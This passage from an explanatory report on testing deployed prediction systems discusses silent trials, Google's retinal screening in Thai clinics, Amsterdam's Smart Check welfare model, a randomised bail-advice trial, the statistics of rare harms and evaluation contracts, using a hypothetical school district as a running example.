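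The length of a silent trial depends on how soon outcomes arrive. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial that covered 1,052 admissions in six months at a children's hospital. The district would have to wait until June to learn who failed, but it could find some faults in the first week. It could count the files that arrive without attendance data and compare the number of flags with the 250 it expects. Chance alone would rarely move that number outside 220 to 280, so 400 flags would mean the inputs, the pupils or the software had changed.

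Nobody has a good estimate of how often silent trials catch serious faults. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for evidence on medical AI after development and included only 18 studies, some of them silent trials. The review found little evidence from live use, most of it from high-income countries and much of it from radiology. It did not search systematically for preprints or hospitals' internal reports, so silent trials may be more common than published studies show. It also found monitoring more useful when linked to a way of correcting problems.

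### Poor images and slow connections in Thai clinics

Some problems appear only when people act on the output. An early example comes from Thailand, which had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists to check them for an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away to be read, which could take up to 10 weeks. Google's deep learning system could detect the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result within 10 minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system.

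The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's report *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its designers had set it to reject poor images to keep it accurate, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet also caused delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

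A silent trial using the clinics' own cameras and connections would have revealed the rejections and delays. It would not have revealed that nurses wasted time retaking and editing photographs, or that patients lost a day's work, because both happened only after someone saw a rejection. The researchers dealt with the unnecessary trips by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside patients' records, instead of referring patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

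*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system's accuracy held up in a supervised study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. Retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists detected 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. If the specialists' reading had always been final, the programme would have missed more disease than the system did alone. A supervised pilot should record every disagreement and later establish whether the system or the specialist was right.

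### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a model, called Smart Check, to screen welfare applications and pick out those that deserved investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of faulty applications. Two linked accounts, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), draw on the city's data and several versions of the model. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, and left out gender, nationality and age.

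The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

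To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to faulty applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more weight to those from people with a Western nationality. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city ended the project in November 2023. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants, hoping to save €2.4 million a year.

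Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose the scores were calibrated on data where half the cases deserved investigation, but only 7% of live applications did. The city's cut-off of 0.56 would then correspond to a real risk of only about 9%:

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096 \text{ (odds)} \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{0.096}{1.096}\approx 9\%$$

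A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily removed the new bias, which is harder to explain. Some of that bias could be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even with no real difference. With rates of 30% and 36.6%, a gap that large would appear less than one time in a hundred. Before a pilot starts, a team should therefore decide how large a gap would end it and how many cases it needs to detect that gap.

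The pilot also lacked a clear comparison with the old process. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, but according to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed the same applications. The Municipality of Amsterdam announced in the Dutch algorithm register that an employee would check the model's label, but an employee who has seen the label can't provide an independent check. Sending a random half of the applications through the old process would have allowed a fair comparison.

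The project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but the city official responsible for social affairs did not think he could justify continuing with a biased model. The pilot served its purpose by exposing the problem before the city adopted the system. But Amsterdam then returned to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased, and repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

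### Measuring whether advice improves decisions

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the courtroom trial mentioned earlier, from Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a risk score made no significant difference to judges' error rates. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can sign a bond without paying. The score uses age and criminal history to recommend one or the other. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation in 1,891 cases.

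The judge made the recommended choice 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 75.5% of the time when shown it. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that people follow a system's advice, since they may have made the same decision without it.

Because of selective labels, nobody can measure the judge's error rate itself. But random assignment makes it possible to measure the *change* in errors. Let $M$ be the share of all cases in which the judge required only a signature and the person then got into trouble, and let $T$ be the share in which the person did not. Both are on record. People who would behave well on a signature bond are equally common in the two halves of the trial, apart from chance, so each additional one who gets such a bond means one fewer needless demand for bail. Therefore:

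$$\text{change in error rate} = \Delta M - \Delta T$$

Say each half has 1,000 cases. Without advice, the judge grants 700 signature bonds, and 140 of those people get into trouble while 560 do not. With advice, the judge grants 720, and 130 get into trouble while 590 do not. The judge therefore makes 10 fewer decisions that are too lenient and 30 fewer that are too harsh, so the error rate falls by 4 percentage points. We still don't know the total number of needless demands for bail.

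The method requires the advice to affect people only through the judge's decision. This would not hold if the judge told people their score and they changed their behaviour as a result. The method also evaluates a decision by how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so it leaves out the harm of keeping someone in jail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that a court that followed the score automatically would demand bail needlessly more often than the judge did. For failures to appear in court, the data support preferring the judge's decisions if one considers a needless demand for bail at least 1.63 times as bad as not demanding it from someone who then fails to appear.

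These are interim results from one county. Judges who saw some of the recommendations may also have applied what they learned to other cases, which would make the advice look less useful than it was. But the finding is consistent with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the wider evidence, in which they conclude that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

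The district can run a useful trial at little cost because it has 250 flagged pupils and only 100 tutoring places. It can assign the places by lottery and compare the failure rates of pupils who get a place and those who don't. If tutoring halves the risk of failing, from 28% to 14%, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If tutoring cuts the risk by only a quarter, the chance is about 25%, and the district would need to combine several years of results. During the trial, though, the pupils with the highest scores would not get priority.

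Testing whether the scores themselves help is harder. To detect a fall in the overall failure rate from 10% to 8%, a trial would need about 3,200 pupils with the system and 3,200 without it. The trial would have to cover several districts, and it would need even more pupils if it assigned whole schools rather than individuals.

### Harms too rare for a pilot to reveal

Suppose the district's pilot covers 300 pupils and nobody comes to serious harm. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

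$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If none of 300 cases shows the harm, the true rate could still be 1%. That would mean 10 pupils a year in the district, or 2,000 in a state that scored 200,000 pupils. A pilot of 300 would miss a harm that affects one pupil in 1,000 about 74% of the time.

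A team needs about 3,000 cases without harm to rule out a harm rate above one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. These figures assume that staff notice every harm and that later cases resemble those in the pilot. If staff notice only half of the harms, a pilot of 300 cases with no recorded harm is compatible with a rate of 2%. A pilot in the two most enthusiastic schools may be a poor guide to the others.

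The numbers are much larger for self-driving cars. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate a difference in severe crashes.

A staged release can gather this evidence while limiting the damage. Each stage should be large enough to rule out the rate of harm the team wants to exclude before expanding further. If the team chooses by lottery which schools start first, it can compare them with the schools still waiting. If no practical stage is large enough, the team should make mistakes easier to reverse.

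### Tying each measurement to a claim

Once a system is live, people may use its data to support conclusions the data don't justify. Lin and colleagues give the example of California's reports on how often self-driving test cars "disengage", or stop driving themselves. The state collected these reports to monitor individual companies. They are a poor basis for ranking the companies' safety, because each company chooses its own roads and testing strategy.

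Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract*, which states first the claim and then the conditions a measurement must meet to support it. They list five ways the claim and the measurement can fail to match.

| Mismatch | In self-driving cars | What the district could write |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the measure is not the thing claimed | Few disengagements need not mean safe driving | "Pupils learn more" requires an independent exam, not just fewer recorded fails |
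| Exposure: the count ignores opportunities | More miles bring more crashes | Report wrong flags per 100 pupils scored |
| Domain: the conditions differ | Results from one city may not apply in another | The claim covers only the schools and year groups in the trial |
| Capture: records miss some events | Companies differ in their access to crash information | Every school logs complaints in the same way |
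| Governance: an interested party controls the evidence | The operator holds the mileage data | Someone outside the project can rerun the analysis |

The proposal is conceptual, and Lin and colleagues have not tested whether contracts lead to better decisions. It also has no entry for failure, so the district should add, for each claim, the result that would make it withdraw that claim. Otherwise, the district can respond to a disappointing trial by weakening the claim and launching the system anyway.

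The governance problem has no complete solution, because the organisation that runs a system usually holds the best data. In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. This let outsiders check the system, although they had to trust the city's figures. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, so a team should store such details before the project begins.

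A team may have no legal duty to run live tests. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, but Article 9 allows, and does not require, testing in real-world conditions. New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, but a bias audit does not show that a tool picks better employees.

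### When to test again

Developers may replace a model before a trial of it has finished. The old result can then overstate or understate how well the new model performs, as the large difference between the two versions of Epic's sepsis model shows. But a trial also measures things that change more slowly than the software, such as whether tutoring works and whether staff have time to read a list. The team needs to repeat only the stages that a change could affect. Kwong and colleagues suggest asking whether the way staff collect data, the patients or setting, or clinical practice has changed. The district could extend these questions into a schedule.

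| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model version, its instructions or a file format | Rerun stored recent cases, then run the new version silently beside the old one |
| The pupils, or how schools record an input | The silent trial |
| The cut-off, what staff see, or who acts on it | The supervised pilot |
| The help that pupils get, or the stakes of the decision | The randomised trial |
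| Nothing known, but the number of flags leaves its usual range | Pause and find the cause |

A better model can also lead staff to stop looking for mistakes, because they rarely find any. The district should therefore test its reviewers on old files again after a major update.

Measuring earlier outcomes can shorten a trial. For silent trials, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an outcome that occurs soon and correlates with the final result. The district could use a test in October, then check in June whether it predicted the final result well.

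Delay can also harm pupils. Filling the 100 places at random from the flagged pupils, rather than from all pupils, would reach about 18 more who would otherwise fail. If tutoring prevents half of these failures, waiting a year to use a model that works means about nine more pupils fail. The district can avoid most of these additional failures by starting the silent trial in the school year before it wants to use the scores, while teachers keep assigning places as they do now.
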